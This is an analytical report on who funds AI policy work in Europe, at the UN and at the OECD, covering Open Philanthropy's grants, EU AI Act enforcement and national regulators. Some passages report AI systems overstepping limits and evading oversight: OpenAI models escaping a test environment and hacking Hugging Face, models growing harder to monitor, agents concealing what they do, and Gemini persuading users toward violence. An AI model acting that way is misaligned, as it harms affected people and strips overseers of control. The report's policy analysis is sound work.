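Open Philanthropy responded by advising other donors individually, and it typically avoided creating pooled funds. Staff said they could usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending. This was a sales pitch, so the multiple may be too high, but it suggests that staff knew of good work that Good Ventures couldn't or wouldn't fund. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million across all causes in 2025, according to Berger, but it isn't clear whether any of them were European.

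The argument about local donors is persuasive but probably explains only part of the grant record. Staff published it in 2025, long after the early grants. By then Open Philanthropy was also funding the Talos Network and Training for Good, so American money was clearly usable in Europe. The argument may help explain why most of that money went into fellowships. An American donor is less awkward for a training programme than for a group that lobbies legislators.

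### Law and politics

An American private foundation usually has two ways to fund a foreign charity. It can establish that the charity is equivalent to an American public charity, or monitor how the charity spends the grant and report on it to the tax authorities. The Coefficient Giving request for proposals listed international governance among its six subjects but warned that local rules on foreign money could also cause delays. India, for example, requires charities to register with the government or get its permission before they accept foreign donations.

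American law generally treats a British charity as being as foreign as a German one, so if legal checks were the main obstacle, grants to Britain should look more like grants to continental Europe than they do. Some British groups, though, have American affiliates that can take the money for them. Local restrictions could matter more in parts of Asia and Africa. The paperwork is also a bigger burden for small grants, because checking a charity takes about the same effort whether it will receive $20,000 or $2 million.

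The political risk is harder to measure. An opponent of strict AI rules could point out that a Brussels group got its money from a co-founder of Facebook. A supporter of strict rules could point out that Muehlhauser was on the board of the AI company Anthropic in 2023, though he held no shares and was unpaid. Such attacks might do real damage in a country already suspicious of foreign influence.

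Political risk can't explain the low funding in all four arenas, however. A travel grant for an engineer to attend a standards committee is unlikely to attract press coverage. The simplest explanation for the thin funding of standards work is that few Open Philanthropy staff had time to look for such work to fund.

### Too few grantmakers

In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving told job applicants that the biggest constraint on its catastrophic-risk work was "people, not funding". In his early post for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser had already said that annual spending on AI governance varied greatly depending on how much time staff had and which opportunities they found.

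Money was available by 2026. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving committed another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in November, and Reid explained that they were speeding up their giving overall. More may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public. Unless funders hire much faster, this money will worsen the shortage of grantmakers.

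The shortage affects small and unfamiliar recipients most. Each grantmaker in the catastrophic-risk division was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, and many directed over $50 million in their first year. Giving away $10 million a year takes 50 grants of $200,000, or about one a week, but only five grants of $2 million. Since an investigation lasts one to three months, a busy grantmaker has reason to favour large grants to organisations that can absorb them. Few groups outside the United States and Britain have reached that size.

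Grantmaking also takes more work in a place with few organisations, because staff have to work out what is missing, find someone who could build it and persuade that person to take the money. Muehlhauser said in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that this requires much more staff time than renewing grants and assessing applications. He returned to the problem in May 2026 in a post under his forum name, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026).

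Still, a funder that is short of staff chooses whom to hire first. The spring round had specialist posts for American policy and China but none for the four arenas, and Coefficient Giving strongly preferred that the American policy specialists live in Washington. People could apply from many countries, so a generalist in Brussels could be hired, but Coefficient Giving said that experience in American policy would be particularly valuable even for the generalist posts.

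The China post shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to hire for a foreign country when it saw a strong enough reason. The post was for a fluent Mandarin speaker who would support cooperation between China and the West, including through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between experts. The leading AI developers are in China and the United States. Open Philanthropy had too few staff to work on everything at once, and the four arenas had to wait largely because it gave priority to those two countries.

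### The 2026 reorganisation

On 9 July 2026 Coefficient Giving split its American policy work from the rest. Caleb Watney, who co-founded the American think tank Institute for Progress, became Coefficient Giving's first managing director of public policy, leading a new US AI policy team. Muehlhauser had helped recruit him to take over that work. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Muehlhauser renamed his team "AI Governance & International Policy". His team may still make some American grants, but the plan is for Watney to take over all of them eventually.

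The split could help the four arenas. Muehlhauser's staff will probably spend less time on Congress, and they now have international policy in their job titles. One of them, Ed Williams, worked on AI data centre policy in the British civil service before joining in May 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ed Williams*. But "international policy" also covers China, and the team still handles the rest of AI governance, such as technical work on evaluating models. Coefficient Giving announced no separate budget for Europe or the UN with the split.

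The American team's plans were much more definite. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* advertised for several grantmakers to work in person in Washington, each of whom would allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. One hire who allocated $20 million in a year would direct more than three times what the four arenas received from all the published grants outside Berkeley.

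The call for applications on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, which closed on 21 August 2026 according to Arizona State University, may bring more money to poorer countries. But little of that money is likely to help their governments decide how to regulate AI models.

Coefficient Giving has also become more willing to create organisations itself. In September 2026 it reported an initial $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff approved the grant 12 days after first speaking with him, which shows that slow procedures need not delay a project the funder badly wants.

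Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, could lead to a new policy institute in Brussels or Nairobi. It compares the institutions AI needs to aviation's certification authorities and incident investigators. But Coefficient Giving thinks that many of the best potential founders currently work at frontier AI companies. Most of those companies are in California, so a search that begins with their staff seems likely to find Americans first. So far, changes to the funder's organisational structure have been more visible than changes to its spending in the four arenas.

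### Was the allocation right?

The best defence of Open Philanthropy's choices is that the leading AI developers are American and the US government has the most power over them. American authorities have direct authority over a company's laboratories, staff and chips. A foreign regulator can mostly just set conditions for selling in its own market, and a company that dislikes them can withdraw its product.

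Even funders who want to spend elsewhere accept much of this. Astralis Foundation's autumn 2026 call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers about $10 million for work on how countries such as France, Canada and Japan can make AI safer. But it concedes that the first AI systems to surpass humans at AI research "will almost certainly be built in the US or China".

Concentrating on the United States also made sense for a small team that knew Washington best. Mistakes are more likely in an unfamiliar political system, and a grant's expected value falls quickly as the risk of doing harm rises. Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a specialist in Brussels also had much less to work on.

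The best reply begins with the EU AI Act, which binds American developers that offer their models in Europe. Only the European Commission enforces its rules for general-purpose models, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains. OpenAI has signed the voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply.

LawAI's analysis also shows why a few specialists could matter. The Act defines a "serious incident" in terms of AI systems, which doesn't fit well with rules for the underlying models. The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, but they are not binding. Finding and proposing fixes for problems like this takes specialists, and a handful of lawyers would cost very little compared with CSET.

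Other governments sometimes act without waiting for the United States. Astralis Foundation points out that Britain pioneered the AI safety institute, which other countries then copied, and that Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together on shared research priorities. These examples weaken the argument that persuading the United States first is the surest way to influence other countries.

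The other half of the reply is that early money goes further where few people give. In Muehlhauser's example, the riskier $1 million grant cost $50,000 per unit of benefit. If a group in Brussels could do equally valuable work with the same odds for $500,000, the cost would fall back to $25,000 per unit, canceling out the penalty for uncertainty about whether the grant would do good or harm.

The Talos Network offers some evidence that modest sums can build a field. It reports that 130 people have graduated from its fellowship since 2022 and that over 70 per cent of them now have jobs that directly shape AI safety policy, some at the EU AI Office. Its alumni have also co-founded organisations, including the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA. These figures come from a Talos job advertisement, and some graduates would surely have found policy jobs anyway. But Open Philanthropy's published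 grants to Talos and Training for Good total only about $2.6 million, less than 2 per cent of what its governance team directed in 2025.

A defender could answer that cheap opportunities are limited by the number of people ready to take them. Talos describes Europe's AI governance field as "still thin" and says it has too few organisations. It is testing a programme to create more, with a full cohort due to start in February 2027. However, the field is thin partly because few donors paid to build it earlier, so this answer is a better defence of any single year's grants than of a decade's.

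A simple model helps show how large the imbalance is. Suppose each doubling of the money spent in a place adds benefit in proportion to the place's importance. The best split then funds each place in proportion to its importance. If American work mattered ten times as much as work in the four arenas combined, the arenas should together receive one dollar for every ten spent in America.

Two American recipients alone, CSET and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, received about $114 million, roughly 21 times the $5.5 million for the arenas. In this model, Open Philanthropy's split was right only if American work mattered more than 20 times as much as work in the arenas. With a deliberately generous estimate of $12.6 million for the arenas, the ratio falls to about nine. The model leaves out what other donors gave, and CSET's founding grant came before the AI Act, when a lopsided split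 was easier to justify. A funder worried mainly about what American companies build could defend a ratio of nine, but a ratio above 20 is hard to defend once European law applied to the same companies.

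## Who paid for AI policy work in Brussels and the European capitals?

Foundations that focus on rights and democracy have given more in published grants to European AI policy than catastrophic-risk funders have. The European AI & Society Fund alone has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, at least five times Open Philanthropy's published grants for AI governance in continental Europe. But the two kinds of donor mostly paid for different work, partly because the AI Act makes one EU office responsible for the most capable models and national authorities in the 27 member states responsible for most other uses of AI.

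### Who enforces the AI Act

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or the French company Mistral's Large 3, can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build products on it. An AI system is the product, such as software that ranks job applicants. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). National authorities enforce most of the rules on systems. If a Polish employer buys a hiring tool that runs on an American model, the Polish authority is responsible for the tool and the AI Office is responsible for the model.

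Some general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as harm to public security. Their developers have extra duties, including testing the models and assessing the risks.

Each member state needs at least two authorities for AI systems. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale and can demand documents and fine companies. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. Marcelin cites researchers who expect this arrangement to produce uneven enforcement because so much depends on each country.

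For donors, this means a group worried about losing control of advanced AI has one main regulator to watch, in Brussels, while a group worried about discrimination in hiring or policing has to follow authorities in every country where it wants the law to work.

### Where enforcement stands in late 2026

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

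On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

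Very few people do this work. The Office's AI safety unit had 36 staff in July, by Stan's count, and about 40 two months later, according to a New York Times article that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

More staff would not solve every problem. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it wasn't clear what the AI Office could do about the breach. Closing a legal gap like this takes lawyers and lawmakers as well as engineers.

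EU lawmakers also postponed much of the Act in 2026. The Council gave its final approval in late June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and member states' trouble setting up their authorities.

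The rules for general-purpose models kept their August 2026 date, so groups that work on frontier models need staff now. Groups that monitor national authorities have gained more than a year to prepare.

### Late and understaffed national authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name two kinds of authority. By 17 June 2026 only nine had named both, according to a tracker by the Future of Life Institute: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden, had draft laws, had announced plans or had named one authority. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither.

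Size and wealth don't explain the pattern well. Malta and Cyprus finished before France and Germany, perhaps because a small country can give the whole job to one existing regulator, as Cyprus did. Larger countries tend to have many sectoral regulators that can each claim part of the work. The Dutch draft, for example, divides it among ten regulators.

The Commission warns in *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* that it can open infringement procedures against countries that are late in naming an authority. This may lead a country to name one, but not necessarily to staff it.

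Germany's law on AI oversight took effect on 29 July 2026 and put the Federal Network Agency in charge, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. A month later, Moraht (2026) reported in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* that the federal government planned no additional posts in the agency's department for services and platforms. The agency also enforces EU laws on online platforms, data and political advertising, and by then it had far fewer staff than it was calculated to need.

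Poland's president signed a law in July creating the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, which would be able to start work in November, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026). In mid-September, days before the public hearing for the post of chair, Łozińska's *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* (2026) reported that there was still only one candidate, a deputy director at the digital ministry. The ministry will also provide the commission's administrative support, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026). These close ties might make it awkward for the commission to investigate the government's own use of AI.

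Foundations can pay outsiders to investigate AI systems, draft complaints and argue for larger regulatory budgets. Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, and an agency with too few investigators is more likely to act on a complaint that includes well-organized evidence. Foundations can't fix staff shortages at regulators by paying salaries, and a regulator that took their money would invite attacks on its independence.

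### What catastrophic-risk money bought in Brussels

Open Philanthropy mainly funded training, through the Talos Network and Training for Good's EU Tech Policy Fellowship. Over several months, fellows study advanced AI and EU lawmaking and meet policymakers in Brussels, and some work at a think tank. The two groups' alumni probably overlap, because Talos says its fellowship began in 2022, when Training for Good was already running one.

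Talos reports 130 graduates, with over 70 per cent of them, or about 90 people, in jobs that directly shape AI safety policy. Open Philanthropy's $2.6 million works out to about $20,000 per graduate, or $29,000 per graduate in such a job. These figures are very rough, because part of the money pays for later cohorts and other donors may have contributed. But even if the fellowship made the difference for only one in four of those 90 people, the cost would be around $115,000 for each of them, not much more than a year's pay for a specialist.

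The AI Office is so small that a few good recruits can matter. Four alumni would make up a tenth of a 40-person unit. (Talos has said that some of its alumni work at the Office, but not how many.)

Training can't replace organisations, though. Someone who joins the AI Office can no longer criticise it in public, publish an independent analysis of its guidelines or campaign for a bigger budget. That work requires groups in Brussels that can keep experienced people for years, and these groups need long-term funding.

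The Future Society, one of the few such groups, is a nonprofit that has worked on EU rules for general-purpose models since before the Act passed. In November 2026 it published an open letter to EU leaders with the Swiss group Pour Demain and the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA). Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. The signatories pointed out that the strictest duties in the Act depend on developers' own declarations, according to Uuk, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including how much computing power a company uses and how its models perform in tests. They also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

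To make these demands usefully, a group needs someone who understands both how developers test models and what the Act lets the Commission do. The Future Society also has influence through Nicolas Moës, who has led the organisation and is vice-chair of the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, works on advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. In 2025 it published a plan for a European AI research institution modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Building such an institution is a different kind of work from enforcing the Act, and would take governments many years and billions of euros.

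Neither organisation received any of Open Philanthropy's published grants for continental Europe, so both have relied on other donors or on grants that aren't public. This is consistent with Open Philanthropy's argument that European policy groups benefit from European money. It also means that the largest catastrophic-risk funder paid to train people for the field but did little, at least publicly, to support the organisations where they might work.

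### Private money for the regulator's tests

Founders Pledge, a charity of entrepreneurs who promise to donate part of their wealth, has funded tests for the AI Office. Its report *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million in total. Sixty per cent went to two groups for work on manipulation, meaning an AI model's ability and willingness to talk people into harmful beliefs or actions.

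FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, received $500,000 for tests it is developing for a consortium working with the AI Office. Its researchers had previously tested whether models would try to persuade users of harmful views when prompted. They found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on these topics by more than 50 percentage points.

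Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month task force to run manipulation tests and give the Office usable measurements before its powers began in August. A $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition could also help. Developers and researchers often get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark because they don't record the test conditions. The coalition has built a common format for results, and the grant pays for a public dashboard where policymakers can compare them.

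Founders Pledge justified the two manipulation grants by arguing that the AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards on manipulation but lacks the capacity. Founders Pledge raises money for grants like these, so it has an interest in describing the Office as weak, but staff numbers from other sources also suggest that the Office lacks capacity. At an assumed cost of €100,000 a year per specialist, the two grants would pay for about six, a substantial addition to a unit of 36.

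The American and British AI institutes also rely on outside experts, and no public body could employ a specialist in every risk, so outside help is not proof of failure. The timing is more worrying, because EU lawmakers agreed on the Act in 2024, yet in the first half of 2026 nonprofits were still looking for private money to build tests that the Office would need in August.

The arrangement is also fragile. A six-month task force can measure the models available during that time, but developers keep releasing new ones, so someone has to keep repeating and updating the tests. If the donors lose interest, the Office will have to pay for that itself or rely on results that no longer describe the models on sale. A company facing a fine could also question tests that private donors paid for, so the Office would be in a stronger position if its own staff could repeat them.

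Here too, recipients' addresses don't reliably show which region a grant serves. Founders Pledge's largest grant for EU enforcement went to a recipient in California, and its $301,600 grant to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, pays for coordination among about 130 organisations in the United States and elsewhere.

### The European AI & Society Fund

The European AI & Society Fund's partners have included the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, Luminate and Germany's Stiftung Mercator. In 2025 the Fund had 17 partners and supported 60 organisations and 14 individual fellows in 27 countries, according to its *Annual report 2025*. More than half of the organisations work on social or environmental justice.

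The Fund's €13.6 million, spread across 27 countries, averages about €100,000 per country per year over five years, or about €84,000 over six. The 27 countries include Britain, so they aren't the same as the EU's 27 members.

This average includes money that doesn't go to national work. Nine two-year grants from January 2026 in the European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database* show how the money can be divided.

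| Recipient | Location given by the Fund | Amount | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Council for Civil Liberties (Enforce) | Ireland, Europe | €200,000 | Working with regulators on AI Act enforcement |
| Foxglove | Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, UK | €160,000 | Challenging Big Tech, data centres and public-sector AI |
| European Digital Rights (EDRi) | Belgium, Europe | €120,000 | Monitoring enforcement, complaints and litigation |
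| Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe | Belgium, Europe | €120,000 | Advocacy on AI law and civil society participation |
| European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance | Netherlands, Europe | €120,000 | Research, training and monitoring of EU law |
| ANEC | Belgium, Europe | €118,800 | Consumer input into technical standards |
| The Good Lobby Italy | Italy | €111,708 | Coordinating a national digital rights network |
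| Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte | Germany, Europe | €105,000 | Legal action on user rights and transparency |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Belgium, Europe | €80,000 | Working with EU institutions on the AI Act |

These grants total about €1.14 million and average €63,000 per recipient per year. Four of them, worth €438,800, are for groups or projects in Brussels that cover all of Europe. Belgium therefore has the largest share, 39 per cent, although very little of that money is for Belgian policy. Ireland is second, with one grant of €200,000, and is an obvious place to spend money on enforcement because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there.

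The Netherlands, Italy and Germany each received one grant of between €105,000 and €120,000. France received only a share of Foxglove's grant, and Spain and Poland received nothing. Nine grants from January 2026 are too few to rank countries over the Fund's lifetime, and a country without a grant that month may well have received one earlier.

The simple average seems too high for national groups. If Brussels received the same 39 per cent of the full €13.6 million, the rest would come to about €62,000 per country per year. That might pay for one experienced person and leave nothing for a lawsuit.

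### Berlin, Paris, Warsaw and Madrid

National capitals matter to funders worried about catastrophic risk because national governments help decide the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, even though national authorities cannot enforce them. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for the most capable models with self-regulation. The binding rules survived, but the three governments had come close to removing the part of the law that matters most to these funders. National governments also vote in the Council, which had to approve the 2026 amendments and will have to approve any later ones.

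Berlin has more AI policy organisations than most capitals. The think tank interface has published work on how to divide responsibility for ChatGPT between two EU laws. The KIRA Center works on risks from advanced AI, and its founder, Daniel Privitera, was a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which brings strategic lawsuits to defend rights, has a €105,000 grant from the European AI & Society Fund. Catastrophic-risk funders also made grants to Berlin in 2026, but none of the published ones seems to be for work on German policy towards frontier models. The largest went to Future Matters, whose coordination work is international. The German government has a lot of influence in the Council and has left its own regulator short of staff, so a group with good contacts in the Bundestag could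 work on both Germany's EU position and the regulator's staffing.

Paris matters partly because Mistral, the EU's best-known developer of general-purpose models, is based there, which gives the French government a commercial reason to want lighter rules. CeSIA is the clearest example of a local group that works on advanced AI and can argue the other side. Talos alumni helped to found it, which is a good result for the fellowships. But a single young organisation can hardly match Mistral's access to policymakers. Astralis Foundation's call on middle powers, which names France, could bring more money, though researchers in several other countries can compete for the same $10 million.

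The best-known group in Warsaw is the Panoptykon Foundation, which began with surveillance and privacy. It belongs to EDRi, so it may benefit from EDRi's €120,000 for monitoring how member states enforce the Act, but a grant to a network doesn't necessarily pay for staff at each member. None of Open Philanthropy's published European grants, and none of Founders Pledge's five, went to a Polish policy organisation. The gap comes at a poor time because the new Polish commission is choosing its leaders and first priorities, and outsiders will probably have more influence on it now than in three years.

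Spain created a special AI supervisory agency in 2023, earlier than most countries, but in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed it as only partly ready because the law naming a notifying authority was a draft. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking group that studies global catastrophic risks, has worked on AI policy in Spain. Its modest $110,000 grant from Open Philanthropy also had to cover Latin America, so only part of the money can have gone to work in Spain.

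All four capitals seem to lack funding for a few people to follow the national government's position on frontier AI full time, in the local language. This would be cheap. Two specialists in each city, at an assumed €80,000 a year each, would cost €640,000 a year, roughly as much as Founders Pledge's two manipulation grants. Doing the same in all 27 EU capitals would cost about €4.3 million a year, between 3 and 4 per cent of what Coefficient Giving's governance team directed in 2025.

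Covering all 27 EU capitals probably isn't worthwhile. A few large countries have most of the influence in the Council, and Europe would struggle to find 54 people who know both frontier AI and the politics of their own capital. But starting with four or five capitals would cost so little that money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A funder would first have to find people who could do the job.

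### Can rights funding replace catastrophic-risk funding?

For enforcement in general, the Fund's €13.6 million is some reason to think that Europe already has enough philanthropic money for AI policy and that catastrophic-risk funders can reasonably spend theirs elsewhere. Seven of the nine grants in the table involve the AI Act, and several pay people to press regulators to use their powers. If EDRi or the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wins a larger budget for the AI Office, the staff who test frontier models may benefit too. Rights groups also did much of the work of resisting the EU's recent push to deregulate. Groups worried about loss of control have reason to welcome this, because a Parliament willing to gut the rules on hiring software may go on to weaken others.

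Both kinds of group also want developers to disclose how they test their models and what has gone wrong, and both benefit from whistleblower protection. Rights groups can also provide access to policymakers. In November 2026 the Act's advisory forum, where companies and civil society advise the Commission, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe as one of its two chairs, according to Uuk. She can put frontier AI on the agenda, and the forum is already considering AI agents as a future topic.

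The overlap is smaller for technical work. Judging by the Fund's descriptions, none of the nine grants pays for testing frontier models or for research on losing control of them. Only the description of the Ada Lovelace Institute's grant mentions the AI Office, and that grant is the smallest of the nine, at €80,000 over two years. Most of the others concern uses of AI that national authorities supervise, or problems such as data centres and the market power of large companies.

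The grantees were never supposed to do that work. Proving that a benefits system discriminates against migrants is a rare and valuable skill, but it doesn't help a lawyer judge whether a developer has properly tested a model's ability to evade monitoring. Hiring someone who can judge that would cost most or all of what an average grantee receives from the Fund in a year, and the group would have to drop other work and explain why to its members.

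The law has a similar split. Lena-Maria Böswald of interface studied how the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, apply to ChatGPT. According to Uuk, she concluded that the Digital Services Act should be the main tool for risks from how people use ChatGPT, such as harm to children or elections. But it doesn't regulate how a company builds or trains the underlying model, so the AI Act is still necessary. Documents produced under one law can help with the other but can't replace it, and the same seems true of the two kinds of funding.

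Manipulation is the best candidate for joint funding. Rights groups worry about chatbots that mislead voters or vulnerable people, and catastrophic-risk groups worry that more capable systems could use persuasion to evade human oversight. The same tests can provide evidence on both. Yet even here, a catastrophic-risk fund paid FAR.AI and Apart Research, and the cost helps explain why. A foundation that gives rights groups grants of €63,000 a year would have had to spend about seven times that amount on one team of machine-learning researchers in California.

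## Who paid for AI governance work around the UN and the OECD?

Governments pay for most of the work on AI at the UN and the OECD, and private donors have spent less there than in Brussels. Since 2021, published grants to a handful of outside groups working on international AI governance have totaled about $5.3 million, nearly half of it from Open Philanthropy. One private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund, has also directly supported the UN's new scientific panel on AI, but the panel's first report doesn't list the amount.

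### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies with a single resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of at most two days where governments discuss the report with companies, researchers and charities. Neither body can regulate or enforce anything, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits both bodies to non-military AI.

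The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research. Unlike the EU AI Office, it cannot test models or demand documents from developers.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The membership includes two Americans, two Chinese, and experts from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

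The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report with 386 references on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report's main warning was that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities. All 193 member states were invited to discuss it at the first Dialogue in Geneva a few days later. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) places the Dialogue among several rival summits that season.

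In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The brief defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Bengio said that three conditions for it had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's practical lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

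### How the UN pays for this

The resolution set no budget. Member states promised no new money and instead asked the Secretary-General to support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources". They also encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, for example by paying travel costs for delegates from developing countries, and said that these contributions should be public.

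The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is funded by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The secretariat wrote that without them the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The list doesn't give amounts or separate cash from help in kind, so readers can't tell whether one donor paid for most of the work.

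The same pages list 21 people in the secretariat. Nine are rapporteurs on loan from other parts of the UN, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. Two handle fundraising and logistics. Only three help the 40 experts draft and edit, and they work for the United Nations University so that the UN's digital office can't direct what they write.

That office, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinates the secretariat. It has only a handful of secured posts and relies heavily on voluntary money, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that UN agencies with overlapping mandates compete for a shrinking pot of donor money, and that some lobby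 governments to strengthen their own role at another agency's expense. He says this was one reason member states didn't want to give the digital office the secretariat, and that they hoped to draw on staff from across the UN instead.

More private money could pay for more drafters, but it could also make the panel less credible. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that the panel warns about the concentration of AI power while three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth pay for it. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They wanted the UN to publish amounts and conditions, pool the contributions so that no donor's money maps onto a particular output, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that first recommended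 the panel.)

The criticism became sharper in September, when a Byline Times investigation found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, and the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest (Ahmed, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, 2026). Oweke had already noted that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms.

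A foundation that wants to help the panel therefore faces a trade-off that hardly arises in Brussels, where think tanks are openly separate from the regulator. A technology billionaire's money pays for as much drafting as the same amount from Germany, but critics can use the billionaire's funding to discredit the result. This is a good reason to fund independent groups around the UN and leave the panel's core costs to governments.

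### The OECD's AI work

The OECD has worked on AI for longer. Its members adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles call for AI that is safe, transparent and accountable, among other things. The organisation also runs groups of experts from governments, companies, universities and charities, who study subjects such as AI incidents and future risks.

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework to go with it. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but developers can choose not to take part.

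Member governments cover the OECD's core budget with dues that depend largely on the size of their economies. Much of its AI work, including the reporting framework, relies on additional voluntary contributions. A government can fund a project it likes for a few years and then stop, so the OECD may find it easier to start a new project than to keep an old one going. Voluntary contributions also give donors some say over which subjects get staff.

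Open Philanthropy supported work at the OECD through Longview, the philanthropic adviser, with the €720,000 grant already mentioned. According to Longterm Wiki, the project examined which policies could reduce existential risk from AI. This was an unusual subject for an economic organisation whose members care greatly about growth and trade. Readers can't tell whether the project changed any policy from a grant description, which records only what the funder hoped for. Even a successful OECD project can be hard to trace, because its ideas would appear in national laws or company practice, probably without naming the funder of the original research.

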